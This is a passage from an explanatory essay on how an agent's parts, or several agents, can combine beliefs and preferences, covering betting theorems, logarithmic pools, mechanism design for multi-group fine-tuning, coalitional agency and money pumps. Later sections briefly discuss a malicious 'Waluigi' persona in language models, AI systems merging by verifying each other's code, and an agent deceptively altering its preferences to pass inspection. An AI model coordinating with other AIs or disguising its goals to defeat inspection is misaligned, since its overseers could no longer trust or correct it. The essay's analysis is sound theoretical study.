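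The rule also selects the cottage for the couple, since each expects a gain of 0.2 by their own forecast. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem does not apply because the rule does not aggregate beliefs and utilities separately. The whole evaluates Alice's prospects with her beliefs and Bob's with his, instead of applying a single forecast to everybody's utilities.

Critch offers another reading of the formula, in which the machine behaves as if a coin toss had decided both how the world works and whose values are correct. Either Alice is right about both, or Bob is. Rain is then evidence for Alice's values as well as for her forecast. Critch calls this reading "a bit unnatural", but suggests that it might explain why some people feel that they can answer moral questions by observing the world. For example, if a person's ambitious part predicted a promotion and the person got it, they might feel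 that ambition was right.

### Would the parts keep the bet?

If the day is dry, Alice gets one cake and Bob gets nine. She accepted the plan because she expected rain, but now she would prefer an even split. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties are still willing to honour them once the bets are settled.

Repeated bets make this harder. Suppose Alice and Bob each keep their own probability of rain from day to day, and it rains on 24 days out of 30. Alice's weight relative to Bob's doubles on each wet day and falls to a third on each dry one, so she ends up with 2²⁴/3⁶, or about 23,000, times his weight. Bob's preferences then count for almost nothing, which gives him a strong reason to leave if he can.

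This happens because Bob never learns. Suppose instead that he starts out thinking the daily chance of rain is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. He then gives every sequence of weather at least half the probability that Alice gives it, so her weight can never be more than twice his. Parts that give some probability to each other's views risk losing much less influence. The couple could also limit how far the weights can move, but if the limit ever mattered, there would be another plan that both of them preferred at the outset.

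Even for parts that cannot leave, it is not obvious that the weights should shift. A part's bad forecasts are a good reason to trust its predictions less, but a much weaker reason to care less about what it wants. In Critch's theorem, the loss of influence is fair only because the part accepted that risk in exchange for a chance of gaining influence. Two people can make such an agreement, but a person's drives can at most be treated as if they had. Someone who ignored their wish for company because their sociable part had misjudged a party would be holding that part to an agreement it never made.

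The theorem also assumes that both players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob learns that Alice has looked at a barometer, he should probably move towards her forecast before betting against it. Critch suggests that one player might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information. The players also have to negotiate their starting weights, because even a plan that serves one player and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal.

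Finally, the players may have reason to misreport their beliefs, as Critch acknowledges. If Alice says that the chance of rain is 0.7, she gets about 7.5 cakes in the rain and 2 on a dry day. Her real forecast is 0.8, so this is worth about 2.48 to her, slightly more than the 2.46 she expects from honesty. Prediction markets are one way to give parts better incentives to reveal their beliefs.

### When a part's beliefs are also its goals

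In a neural network, it may be impossible to separate what a part believes from what it wants. Lee and colleagues' model, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses one probability distribution for both. A part's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, which forecasters call the log score. Lee and colleagues chose this score because training a language model usually means maximising the log probability of its training text. Many networks also produce their output by adding up scores and converting the totals to probabilities, which is equivalent to logarithmic pooling if each component supplies some of the scores.

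The whole draws its outcome from a pool of the parts' distributions. A part benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the pool P than under its own distribution Pᵢ. Its gain is the sum, over all outcomes, of

[P(o) − Pᵢ(o)] × log Pᵢ(o)

#### Two outcomes

With only two outcomes, some part always loses unless the parts are identical. If part i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the gain simplifies to

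(x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ))

The logarithm is positive if xᵢ is above one half and negative if it is below, so a part gains only when the pool assigns a higher probability than the part does to the outcome the part favours. But the pool always lies between the parts' own probabilities. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, the equally weighted logarithmic pool is about 0.79, so the more moderate part gains 0.08 and the more extreme one loses 0.25. If they are 0.8 and 0.4, the parts favour different outcomes and both lose.

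#### Why linear pools always fail

A linear pool can't benefit every part, however many outcomes there are. A part's welfare under a pool P is its expected log score, which is highest when the part's own distribution is P, so no part's welfare can exceed the sum of P(o) log P(o). This sum measures how concentrated a distribution is. The pool is a weighted average of the parts' distributions, so if those differ, its sum is lower than the weighted average of theirs. Each part's own sum is its welfare before joining, so the weighted average of the parts' gains is negative and at least one part loses.

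A linear pool amounts to picking one part at random and letting it choose the outcome, so each part risks getting an outcome chosen by another part that strongly disagrees with it.

#### Three outcomes

Logarithmic pools can benefit every part when there are at least three outcomes. For example, two equally weighted parts might have the distributions (0.299, 0.001, 0.7) and (0.001, 0.299, 0.7). Both like the third outcome best, but their second choices differ, and each gives almost no probability to the other's second choice.

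| Pool | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome | Each part's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.7 | −0.849 |
| Logarithmic | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.953 | 0.087 |

In the logarithmic pool, each part nearly vetoes the other's second choice, so most of the probability of those two outcomes moves to the outcome both parts like best. This raises each part's expected welfare from about −0.618 to −0.531. The linear pool doesn't shift probability this way, and each part suffers from a 15 percent chance of an outcome it considers almost impossible.

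Lee and colleagues use distributions of this kind to prove that, for any number of parts and any positive weights, there are cases where every part gains. But some sets of parts cannot all gain under any weights, for example when each part is nearly certain of a different outcome.

### What the log score rewards

The gain in the example is real within the model, but it is doubtful whether it measures how well a part does. Lee and colleagues show that a part's gain equals

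H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the pool differs from the part's own distribution and is never negative. A part can therefore gain only if the pool is more concentrated than its own distribution. In the example, entropy falls by 0.395 and the divergence is 0.308, so the part gains the difference, 0.087.

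A part can benefit from concentrating its probabilities without joining a pool. If the first part squares its own probabilities and rescales them, its distribution becomes roughly (0.154, 0, 0.846) and its welfare rises by 0.13, which is more than it gains by joining the pool. Its welfare would rise by about 0.26 if the third outcome were certain. The part's original distribution was therefore a poor choice by its own measure of welfare.

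Whether this matters depends on what the probabilities mean. If they describe someone who wants pizza on 70 percent of evenings and sushi on most of the others, then getting pizza on 95 percent of evenings would be worse for them, although the log score counts it as an improvement. But if we measured welfare only by how closely the whole matched a part's distribution, no part could gain by joining a pool whose distribution differed from its own. The log score makes more sense if the part always prefers pizza and sometimes orders sushi by mistake, because joining the pool then helps it make fewer mistakes.

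Concentrating probability on an outcome that a part considers unlikely would harm that part, so concentration alone is not enough to produce a gain. But every gain requires concentration, and some of the gain may have nothing to do with cooperation. A fairer test would compare the pool with the best a part could do by sharpening its own distribution. No pool could pass if the part were free to make its favourite outcome certain, so the benefits in the model depend on assuming that parts cannot do this alone.

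### Splitting the parts again

If we replace a part with smaller parts whose logarithmic pool is that part's distribution, and divide its weight among them in proportion to their weights in that pool, the whole's distribution does not change. This consistency is useful for describing agents within agents, but it also makes decomposition easy. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into as many distinct parts as we like, for any weights that are not all on one part. We can also specify some of the parts in advance.

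A part can gain even when the smaller parts that make it up lose. For example, the part with the distribution (0.299, 0.001, 0.7) can be split into two equally weighted parts. Dividing the probability of the third outcome by ten and rescaling gives the first, which is about (0.808, 0.003, 0.189). Multiplying that probability by ten instead and rescaling gives the second, which is about (0.041, 0.0001, 0.959). The whole's distribution does not change, and the original part still gains 0.087, but the first smaller part loses about 1.23 and the second loses about 0.15.

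Whether every part benefits from the combination depends on how finely we divide the agent. Each exact copy of a part gains as much as the original. But if we take the whole's distribution as given and split it into parts that differ very slightly from it, those parts usually cannot all gain.

### Personas in language models

Some AI researchers claim that training a language model to have a good trait, such as helpfulness, can make the opposite trait easier to elicit. They call this the Waluigi effect, after the malicious counterpart of the video-game hero Luigi. Lee and colleagues apply the model to this effect by treating Luigi and Waluigi as parts of a logarithmic pool and examining what happens when Luigi's weight rises.

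By the theorem, if Luigi's weight rises by a large enough amount and the whole's behaviour may change only slightly, a part opposed to Luigi must gain weight unless parts aligned with Luigi lose some. For example, suppose Waluigi's log probabilities are the negatives of Luigi's, apart from a constant, and all the other parts are neutral. Keeping the whole's behaviour unchanged then requires raising Waluigi's weight by exactly as much as Luigi's.

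This argument depends mostly on the limit on how far behaviour can change. Developers often limit how far training can move a model, to preserve its abilities, but they also want its behaviour to improve. If the limit is loose enough to allow that improvement, the theorem does not imply that Waluigi must grow.

In another theorem, Lee and colleagues prove that when only a small change to the model is allowed, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can make a harmful outcome less likely than strengthening Luigi alone can. This works because Waluigi adds a direction in which the whole's probabilities can move. The direction must be new and must affect the probability of the harmful outcome, but the proof doesn't require it to be malicious, so a new benevolent persona that met the same two conditions would also help. The comparison doesn't count the change needed to bring out Waluigi,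 since it allows as much change afterwards as the other method gets in total.

These theorems are about small changes to probability distributions, and they do not show that training has these effects in a real language model. Lee and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical baseline and say that a "persona" in it need not correspond to any identifiable mechanism. An experiment would have to identify the two personas independently, strengthen one, and measure whether the other also grew stronger. To test the advice about suppression, it would also have to compare the two training methods at the same total change to the model, including the change needed to produce Waluigi.

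## Decision procedures that the parts cannot profitably game

Weighted sums and bargaining solutions take the parts' utilities as known. If the only way to learn a part's utilities is to ask, the part may gain by lying, as Alice could by misstating her forecast of rain. A part that does badly under an agreed bargain may also gain by breaking it. Ngo therefore argues that parts should look for an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each part does best by reporting truthfully and following the rules.

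### How a part gains by lying

With equal weights on their original utilities, Alice and Bob choose Boston over Atlanta by 4 to 3. If Alice claims that Atlanta is worth 10 to her instead of 2, Atlanta wins by 11 to 4. Range normalisation blocks this lie, because her best option always counts as 1 and her worst as 0. A part can still lie about the options in between.

Suppose a person's ambitious and sociable parts can choose among five weekend plans. The whole adds their range-normalised utilities with equal weights.

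| Plan | Ambitious part | Sociable part | Honest sum | Ambitious part's false report | Sum after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly work | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Half and half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Mostly friends | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| All friends | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lie changes the choice from "half and half" to "mostly work", which raises the ambitious part's utility from 0.75 to 0.9 and lowers the sociable part's to 0.5. If the sociable part lies in the same way, "mostly work" and "mostly friends" tie, and a coin toss between them gives each part an expected utility of 0.7. Each part does better by lying whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both were honest.

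Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, found the same problem in training one language model for several groups of users, such as hospitals with different specialities. The training rule maximises the groups' total expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that if a group values some responses more than others and gives every response a reward above zero, it can gain by understating its reward for the response it likes least, whatever the other groups report.

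For example, suppose the original model gives two responses equal probability. One group's rewards for them are 1 and 0.5, and another group's are 0.5 and 1. Honest reports leave the probabilities equal, so the first group expects a reward of 0.75. If it reports 1 and 0 instead, then under a standard penalty the probability of its favourite response rises to about 0.62, and its expected reward rises to 0.81. Experiments with real language models also found that groups can gain by lying.

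### Charging for influence

Sun and colleagues' remedy is to charge each group an extended form of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment from auction theory. In the basic form of VCG, each participant pays for the loss that its report causes the others. Suppose Alice's and Bob's utilities are in units of money. Without Bob, Alice would choose Atlanta. His report moves the couple to Boston, which costs her 1, so he pays 1. Alice pays nothing, because Bob would choose Boston without her. If she exaggerated enough to get Atlanta, she would gain 1 but pay 2, the amount Bob would lose.

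Alice must not receive Bob's payment. If she did, she could raise it to 1.9 by claiming that Atlanta was worth 2.9 to her, and Boston would still win. This requirement makes the method hard to apply inside a person. Drives have no money, and if a drive gave up influence over later decisions instead, the other drives would gain that influence and have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

A less demanding aim is to keep the gains from lying small. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method ε-strategyproof if nobody can gain more than ε by misreporting. The paper also measures how far the resulting model's average benefit to the participants falls short of the best possible, since a method could prevent all gains from misreporting by ignoring the reports, which would make it useless.

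In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under any procedure without payments or chance, the parts can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings unless one part is a dictator. The theorem applies if at least three options can win and the parts may rank the options in any order. A procedure can therefore escape it by offering only two options, by using chance, or by applying only where the parts' preferences have a special form.

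### Bargaining over procedures

An agent's parts can bargain over the outcome of a single decision. To do the same for many decisions, they would have to agree on what to do in every possible situation, and Ngo argues that no realistic agent could write such a plan. A weighted sum of the parts' utilities does extend to new situations, but it requires the parts to report their preferences honestly and doesn't protect them individually once they have merged. Ngo instead proposes that the parts bargain over methods of making decisions, which they can then apply to problems they did not foresee.

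Ngo calls an agent organised in this way "coalitional". *Coalitional agency* treats goals as parts with their own interests. It also assumes that the agent wants to make its goals more systematic, and that this wish has to bargain with the goals themselves. A simple goal that secured its influence early can then keep it after other goals have become more sophisticated. Ngo's example is childhood goals, which still affect an adult's behaviour.

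It is unclear why later parts would honour such arrangements when no outsider enforces them. Ngo suggests an argument from symmetry, that if I break my past self's commitments, I have no reason to expect my future self to keep mine. But Ngo concedes that the pressure to break a commitment could be huge if the earlier self was badly mistaken. The argument is also weaker for rival parts than for successive selves, because a part that expects to stay in control has little need for other parts' promises. Procedures that give every part something to gain from the next decision rely less on parts keeping their commitments than a single coin toss that settles everything.

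### Cut-and-choose

In Ngo's first example, two people share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a piece. The cutter reveals which two pieces they consider equal, and the chooser reveals which piece they prefer. Each can guarantee themselves at least half the cake by their own valuation without knowing the other's tastes.

A cutter who knows the other's tastes can do better. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half lemon, and the whole cake is worth 10 to Alice and 10 to Bob. Alice likes both flavours equally, but Bob cares only about the chocolate. Alice can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, worth just over 5 to him, and Alice keeps a piece worth almost 7.5 to her.

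The chooser can also exploit the cutter's expectations. If Bob has convinced Alice that he likes only lemon, she will put slightly more than half the lemon in one piece and leave all the chocolate in the other. He then takes the second piece, worth 10 to him, and leaves her with about 2.5. Alice could have protected herself by making two pieces she liked equally. The guarantee of half is therefore secure, but anyone who tries to get more must rely on information the other person may have falsified.

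Cut-and-choose works only for things that the parts can divide and consume separately, so Alice and Bob cannot use it to decide where to live. One reader of Ngo's proposal nevertheless saw a version of it in good self-therapy, where the part leading the process can make offers to the other parts but cannot force them to accept.

### Dividing decisions and drawing lots

An agent can also give each part sole control of one type of decision. The parts don't have to report any utilities, so they cannot gain by misreporting them. This can work very well when different decisions matter to different parts. Jenny, who was torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality, could follow common-sense morality when deciding whether to kill one person to save two, and utilitarianism when deciding where to donate. Bargaining over both decisions together would lead to the same choices. Kaczmarek and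 colleagues similarly divide a donor's money among moral theories.

The parts still have to agree on who controls what, and each has a reason to overstate how much it cares about the most valuable decisions. They may later dispute the boundaries. If the ambitious part controls working hours and the sociable part controls evenings, either could claim a dinner with clients. One part's choices can also use up time or money that another part needs. Ngo nevertheless sees clear boundaries as a possible defence against what the economist Robin Hanson calls organisational rot, in which an organisation works worse as its divisions become entangled.

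The agent can draw lots to choose which part makes each decision, instead of dividing the decisions by type. The chosen part then has no reason to pick anything but its favourite option. However, this procedure makes no allowance for good compromises, such as a weekend split between work and friends. A part can also gain by influencing what counts as one decision, or by using its turn to make a choice that will restrict the others later.

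In a delegation procedure, one part chooses which of the others will decide. A cautious part might choose whether the ambitious or the sociable part plans the summer. It has to reveal only which of the two it expects to serve its interests better. But the candidates can promise a cautious plan and then do what they like, or behave well in small matters until they get control of an important one.

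Voting between two options is harder to abuse, because a part can only hurt its chances by voting for the option it likes less. But a part can gain by voting that way when the agent uses a series of votes to choose from a longer list. Majorities of the rent, commute and size parts, for instance, prefer flat A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the parts vote on A and B first, A wins and then loses to C, the rent part's last choice. The rent part would do better to vote for B in the first round, because B would then beat C. Whoever sets the order of the votes has even more power, since each flat can win in some order.

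### Markets for beliefs and auctions for actions

Ngo also approaches the problem from active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats goals as strongly held predictions, which an agent acts to fulfil. When parts make conflicting predictions, the usual method is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. This gives parts a reason to exaggerate. If Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 and Bob thinks it is 0.4, their simple average is 0.6. Alice can raise the average to 0.7, closer to her real view, by claiming to be certain of rain.

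A prediction market makes such claims costly. Suppose a share pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and its price is 0.6. If Alice thinks the probability of rain is 0.8 and Bob thinks it is 0.4, Alice expects a profit of 0.2 on each share she buys, and Bob expects the same on each share he sells. The price combines their beliefs according to how much each is prepared to stake. Parts can specialise in the subjects they know best and profit from correcting contradictions. For instance, if a share in rain and a share in dry weather together cost less than 1, anyone who buys both is sure to make money.

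Markets reward accuracy only if the traders care more about their profits than about how the agent uses the forecast. Suppose the couple will go to the lakeside cottage only if the market puts the chance of rain below 0.5. Bob might sell shares in rain at a price he considers too low because the trip is worth more to him than the money he expects to lose. Others can profit by trading against him, so manipulation is expensive when there are many well-funded traders. An agent with only a few parts has little of this protection.

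Ngo doubts that a prediction market would be enough to choose actions. A part can profit by predicting any piece of a complicated plan, but a part that wants the plan to happen must control all the pieces. If the agent picks the plan with the highest claimed value, every part has a reason to exaggerate. Ngo suggests an auction, based on the existing BRIA framework, in which parts bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it produces. A part that expects a reward of 10 would then lose by bidding 12.

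However, a part might also bid less than 10. If it expects the next-highest bid to be 6, it will want to bid only slightly more, and it will lose to a worse plan if the rival bids 7. Charging the winner the second-highest bid removes this incentive, because a part's own bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays. But another reader pointed out that a part might still overbid now to mislead its rivals and gain from their mistakes later. The parts must also agree in advance on what counts as a reward, which is difficult when they want different things.

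### Voting on values in the moral parliament

No observation can settle whether work or friendship matters more, the way the weather shows whose forecast was better, so for values Ngo proposes a vote, using the method that Newberry and Ord recommend for the moral parliament. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls the version of the parliament that Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 "under-specified". Under the voting rule that Newberry and Ord add, the delegates negotiate, each casts one vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

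Without negotiation, this is the same as choosing a decider at random, and every delegate should vote for its favourite. Negotiation makes compromise possible. Suppose the ambitious part has 60 delegates and the sociable part has 40. If the ambitious delegates vote for work and the sociable ones vote for friends, the ambitious part expects 0.6 and the sociable part 0.4. If they all vote for half and half, both parts get 0.75.

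Even a large majority can gain from compromise. With 80 delegates, the ambitious part would refuse to switch all its votes from work to half and half, because it already expects 0.8 and half and half is worth only 0.75 to it. But it can offer to switch 20 votes if the sociable part switches its 20 as well. Work then has a 60 percent chance and half and half has 40 percent, so the ambitious part expects 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9, and the sociable part expects 0.3 instead of 0.2. Under ordinary majority voting, the ambitious part could ignore the minority.

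The lottery makes honest voting safe, but it doesn't enforce these deals. In the 60–40 case, the ambitious delegates can break the deal by voting for work while the sociable delegates vote for half and half as agreed. The ambitious part then expects 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 instead of 0.75, while the sociable part expects only 0.3. The two sides could prevent this by casting conditional ballots, which count for the compromise only if the other side's ballots do too.

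In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing among pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40 percent credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30 percent in one that also counts vertebrates, 10 percent in one that counts all animals, and 20 percent in a ban on pork. Newberry and Ord think her delegates would probably settle on the curry, since none of them strongly objects to it. But the human-welfare theory ranks the curry last, because Kira would enjoy it least, and the vertebrate theory doesn't count harm to clams. If dinner is the only decision, the linguine seems a more natural compromise for these two theories' delegates, who hold 70 percent of the votes. The curry is more plausible if the remaining delegates can offer concessions on other decisions.

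#### Lotteries nobody wants to run

A lottery can select an option that almost every delegate opposes. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates negotiate and vote believing there will be a lottery, but that the option with the most votes then wins. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real politicians would see through the deception, but moral theories are not people, so we can stipulate that their delegates don't know. They note that one could also stipulate that the delegates don't vote strategically.

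That is reasonable if the parliament is a thought experiment about what a person should do. It doesn't help with parts as Ngo conceives them, because they understand their situation. An ambitious part with 60 percent of the votes would realise that it was certain to win and stop offering compromises.

#### Extreme opening positions

Ngo points out a weakness that remains even with a real lottery. Because the parts negotiate from what would happen without a deal, they can gain by starting from extreme positions. Suppose the ambitious part, with 60 percent of the votes, threatens to vote for a plan to work all weekend and cancel the summer holiday. This plan is worth 0.9 to the ambitious part and −1 to the sociable part. Without a deal, the sociable part would then expect 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, instead of 0.4. It would therefore accept a weekend of nothing but work, which is worth 0 to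 it and 1 to the ambitious part.

The parts could limit such threats by restricting which options can receive votes, but Newberry and Ord allow delegates to introduce new options because good compromises often depend on them. Enforcing a rule against insincere proposals would require knowing what each part really wants, which was the original problem. The ROSE value, which limits the reward for threats, might be a better starting point for the negotiations, but calculating it also requires the parts' true utilities.

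### Would bargaining parts arrive at such a procedure?

Ngo's "coalitional agency hypothesis" is that expected utility maximisers that bargained over how to make decisions would often converge on something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. If so, we could still attribute beliefs and goals to the whole. Its beliefs would be the prices in its prediction market, and its goals would be the results of its votes. Since a lottery vote assigns a probability to each outcome, the whole could judge a plan by how closely the plan's expected results matched those probabilities.

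The main formal support is Critch's theorem that parts with different beliefs should let their influence depend on whose predictions come true. Ngo reads this as evidence that bargaining leads to something like a prediction market. But the theorem assumes the parts' beliefs and utilities are known, so it supports betting between parts more than it supports any incentive-compatible way to arrange the bets.

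Nobody has proved the hypothesis or stated it precisely enough to prove. Ngo calls the work "vague and tentative" and lists several open questions, including which axiom should replace independence and whether some class of procedures makes it easy to find one close to the Nash solution. It is also unclear whether procedures that work separately would work together. Even if the market and the auction would each be safe alone, a part might deliberately lose money in the market to change the forecast that other parts use when bidding.

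### Why not merge efficiently?

A critic of Ngo's proposal replied that two agents who merge should choose a point on the Pareto frontier, since otherwise a different merger would be better for both. The frontier argument implies that the merged agent then maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, perhaps after a coin toss to choose the weights. On this view, Ngo's procedures only waste opportunities to make both agents better off.

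Ngo answers that the parts may be unable to build the efficient agent. In a marriage, one spouse could avoid inconsistent choices by making all the decisions and giving proper weight to the other's interests. But the other spouse would have to trust the first to keep doing so after gaining complete power. Ngo thinks most couples would prefer to share power and accept some inefficiency, as democratic countries do. Outsiders can also exploit a merged agent. If one of Alice's allies sells the agent pies more cheaply on condition that Alice eats them, the agent may spend Bob's resources on feeding her.

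The two positions are compatible. Suppose the parts agree on the probabilities and consider only procedures that they would all follow honestly. They can draw lots between these procedures, so the frontier argument applies, and every Pareto-optimal procedure among them maximises some weighted sum of the parts' expected utilities. The critic is therefore right about how to choose a procedure. But the individual decisions it produces need not maximise any weighted sum, because some of them serve to keep the parts honest, so Ngo is right that the procedure itself may not behave like an expected utility maximiser.

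### Mergers that the parts can verify

The parts would not need safeguards against lying if they could inspect each other. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AI systems will probably coordinate much more easily than people, for example by combining their utility functions into one agent. Another of Ngo's critics, using an idea from Tim Freeman, described how one system could prove to another what code it runs. Both systems monitor the construction of a replacement for the first system to check that it runs the stated code. The first system then gives the replacement all its resources and shuts down.

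Ngo sees two problems with this. The systems can merge their utility functions only if their code states them explicitly, and a neural network's code does not. An agent might also change its real preferences to get a better deal. Alice could change herself so that living in Boston would be worth −10 to her. Atlanta would then have the higher weighted sum, 3 to −7, and an inspection would confirm that she was telling the truth.

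The critic suggested that the systems could reconstruct each other's original preferences from training records and base the merger on those, or develop ways to reveal their workings if the other side does the same. Ngo replied that detecting deception is hard when the deceiver is equally intelligent, and that a sincere change of goals can look much like a better disguise. If verification became reliable, the case for burdensome safeguards would be much weaker. It would also be weaker for parts that cannot prosper separately, such as the organs of an animal, which survive or die together. One critic noted that a Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialised organisms, behaves so much like a single animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish.

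### A single agent that listens

Another objection is that an agent can get these benefits without consisting of parts. A single agent could decide which real or hypothetical agents to listen to, and act as their coalition would recommend. Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could make separate contracts with each other. One can describe a company that way, but it is much easier to explain its behaviour by referring to a policy that covers all its employees, or to the political battles over that policy.

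The critic accepted that companies are worth studying, but saw no reason to define agency in terms of them. When combining the preferences of several parts, the definition matters less than who can stop consulting them. If a single agent consults the parts by choice, they depend on its goodwill, like the spouse without power in Ngo's example. A person whose drives have no say may be content with that arrangement, but two people or two states would want a procedure that neither could end alone.

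## Testing the combined agent for exploitation and self-defeat

Even an agreed rule may serve the agent badly over a series of choices. It might let an outsider take the agent's money, or lead to choices that leave every part worse off. If the rule leaves some options unranked, the agent might end up with an option worse than the one it started with. Anyone who combines the parts' preferences can check for these failures before relying on the result.

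### The penny offer

Alice and Bob plan to go to California if Bob gets the job offer and to Atlanta otherwise. Bob doesn't get the job, and someone offers to arrange a move to Boston for a penny. If the couple rank the cities again by the product of their utilities, Boston beats Atlanta by 3 to 2, so they pay. But they could have chosen Boston as their backup at the start for free.

They lose the penny only if the job offer fails, so the loss is not certain. A seller can make it certain by approaching them earlier, when their backup is Boston and the job offer still has an 80 percent chance. At that point Atlanta is the better backup, by 9.84 to 8.6, so they pay a penny to switch to it. If the job offer then fails, they pay another penny to switch back. They end up where the original plan would have taken them, but one penny poorer in California or two pennies poorer in Boston. A series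 of trades like this is called a money pump. The seller could charge far more than a penny, because the couple would each give up as much as 0.13 units of utility for the first switch.

Whether the pump works depends on how the couple treat their later choices. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) distinguishes three approaches. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now and reconsiders at every step. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will carry out. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it later ranks another option higher.

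| Approach | Pay to make Atlanta the backup? | Pay to switch back to Boston? | Pennies paid if the job offer comes | Pennies paid if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Sophisticated | No | No need | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |

The naive couple need no memory or willpower, but anyone who knows their preferences can take their money. The sophisticated couple foresee that they would pay to return to Boston, so they don't pay for Atlanta. They keep their pennies but end up with a plan they rank lower. Alice is worse off, with an expected utility of 1 instead of 1.2, while Bob's rises from 8.2 to 8.6. The couple would pay to have fewer options, for example by putting a non-refundable deposit on a house in Atlanta.

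The resolute couple pay one penny for Atlanta as the backup, and they get it. This isn't a sure loss, because the original plan would never have taken them to Atlanta. The drawback is that they must live in Atlanta while ranking Boston higher, and Bob must not undo the arrangement. This is easier for two people who can sign a contract than for two drives.

A VNM agent doesn't face this dilemma. Its preferences satisfy independence, so it ranks Atlanta and Boston the same way before and after the job offer fails, and all three approaches lead to the same choices.

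The pump also works on a naive agent that values each lottery as its most cautious part does. With the exponential and power utility functions from the theory of cautious expected utility, such an agent values a 25 percent chance of $3,000 at $530 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000 at $535, so it will pay a dollar to swap the first for the second. The seller then runs the second lottery in two stages. The agent has a 25 percent chance of passing the first stage, and if it passes, it has an 80 percent chance of winning $4,000 in the second. An agent that passes the first stage will pay another dollar to swap the 80 percent chance, which it values at $2,904, for a sure $3,000. Over both stages, the agent has the same 25 percent chance of $3,000 that it started with, and it has paid at least one dollar.

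### Harm to every part

A rule can also fail even if no outsider exploits it. *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson 2021) examines a rule that applies a function *f* to each person's expected well-being and adds the results. The function is increasing and strictly concave, so each extra unit of a person's expected well-being counts for less than the one before, which gives priority to people with worse prospects. The logarithm is one such function, so the geometric ranking with equal weights is a special case of this rule.

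In Gustafsson's example, given here with illustrative numbers, a fair coin will decide whether Alice or Bob is offered a year abroad. If the couple accept, the one with the offer gets a utility of 17 and the other gets 5. If they decline, each gets 10. After the toss, the product of their utilities is 17 × 5 = 85 if they accept and 10 × 10 = 100 if they decline, so they decline whoever gets the offer.

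| Plan made before the toss | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline either offer | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Accept only Alice's offer | 13.5 | 7.5 | 101.25 |
| Accept only Bob's offer | 7.5 | 13.5 | 101.25 |
| Accept either offer | 11 | 11 | 121 |

By following the rule after the toss, the couple each get an expected utility of 10, when they could both have had 11.

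The same problem arises for any strictly concave *f*, not just the logarithm, because some loss lowers *f* by more than a slightly larger gain raises it. The rule then rejects a trade that gives one person the gain and the other the loss. But if each person is equally likely to receive the gain, a plan that always accepts the trade would make both better off in expectation.

Unequal weights don't prevent this either. Suppose Alice's weight is 2/3, so the couple rank options by the square of her utility multiplied by his. Declining scores 10² × 10 = 1,000. If one offer gives them (13.5, 4.5) and the other gives them (7.5, 16.5), accepting the first scores about 820 and accepting the second about 928, so they decline both. A policy of accepting whichever offer came would have given each of them an expected utility of 10.5 instead of 10.

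Being sophisticated doesn't help the couple, because they have nothing to choose until after the toss. Gustafsson shows that the same difficulty affects any version of the rule that treats the choices still ahead as if they were the whole decision problem. We can't defend the rule by saying that the couple could predict they would decline, and so "accept either offer" was never a real option, because the only thing stopping them from accepting is the rule being tested.

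A weighted sum with fixed weights passes this test if the parts agree on the probabilities. With equal weights, accepting totals 22 and declining totals 20, so the couple accept either offer. More generally, choosing the highest weighted sum after each possible event gives the highest weighted sum of expected utilities beforehand. If the weights are positive, no other plan is then better for every part.

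Majority voting can leave every part worse off even when it produces no circles. Suppose three parts vote on three proposals, each of which raises the utility of two parts by 1 and lowers the third's by 3, with a different part losing each time. Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each part's utility changes by 1 + 1 − 3 = −1.

#### What resolute choice costs

A couple who choose a plan before the toss and stick to it will accept either offer, because that plan has the highest product. Resolute choice therefore solves the problem for the geometric ranking, but Gustafsson raises two objections to it.

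The first difficulty is that the starting point is arbitrary. The couple could evaluate plans from before the toss, from the day they met, or from some earlier time. If each agent starts from their first choice, and Alice's decision about her offer and Bob's about his are their first choices, both will start from after the toss and decline. Starting from the beginning of time would avoid this, but it is doubtful that people had an expected well-being then if they might never have existed. A drive that a person develops in middle age raises a similar difficulty.

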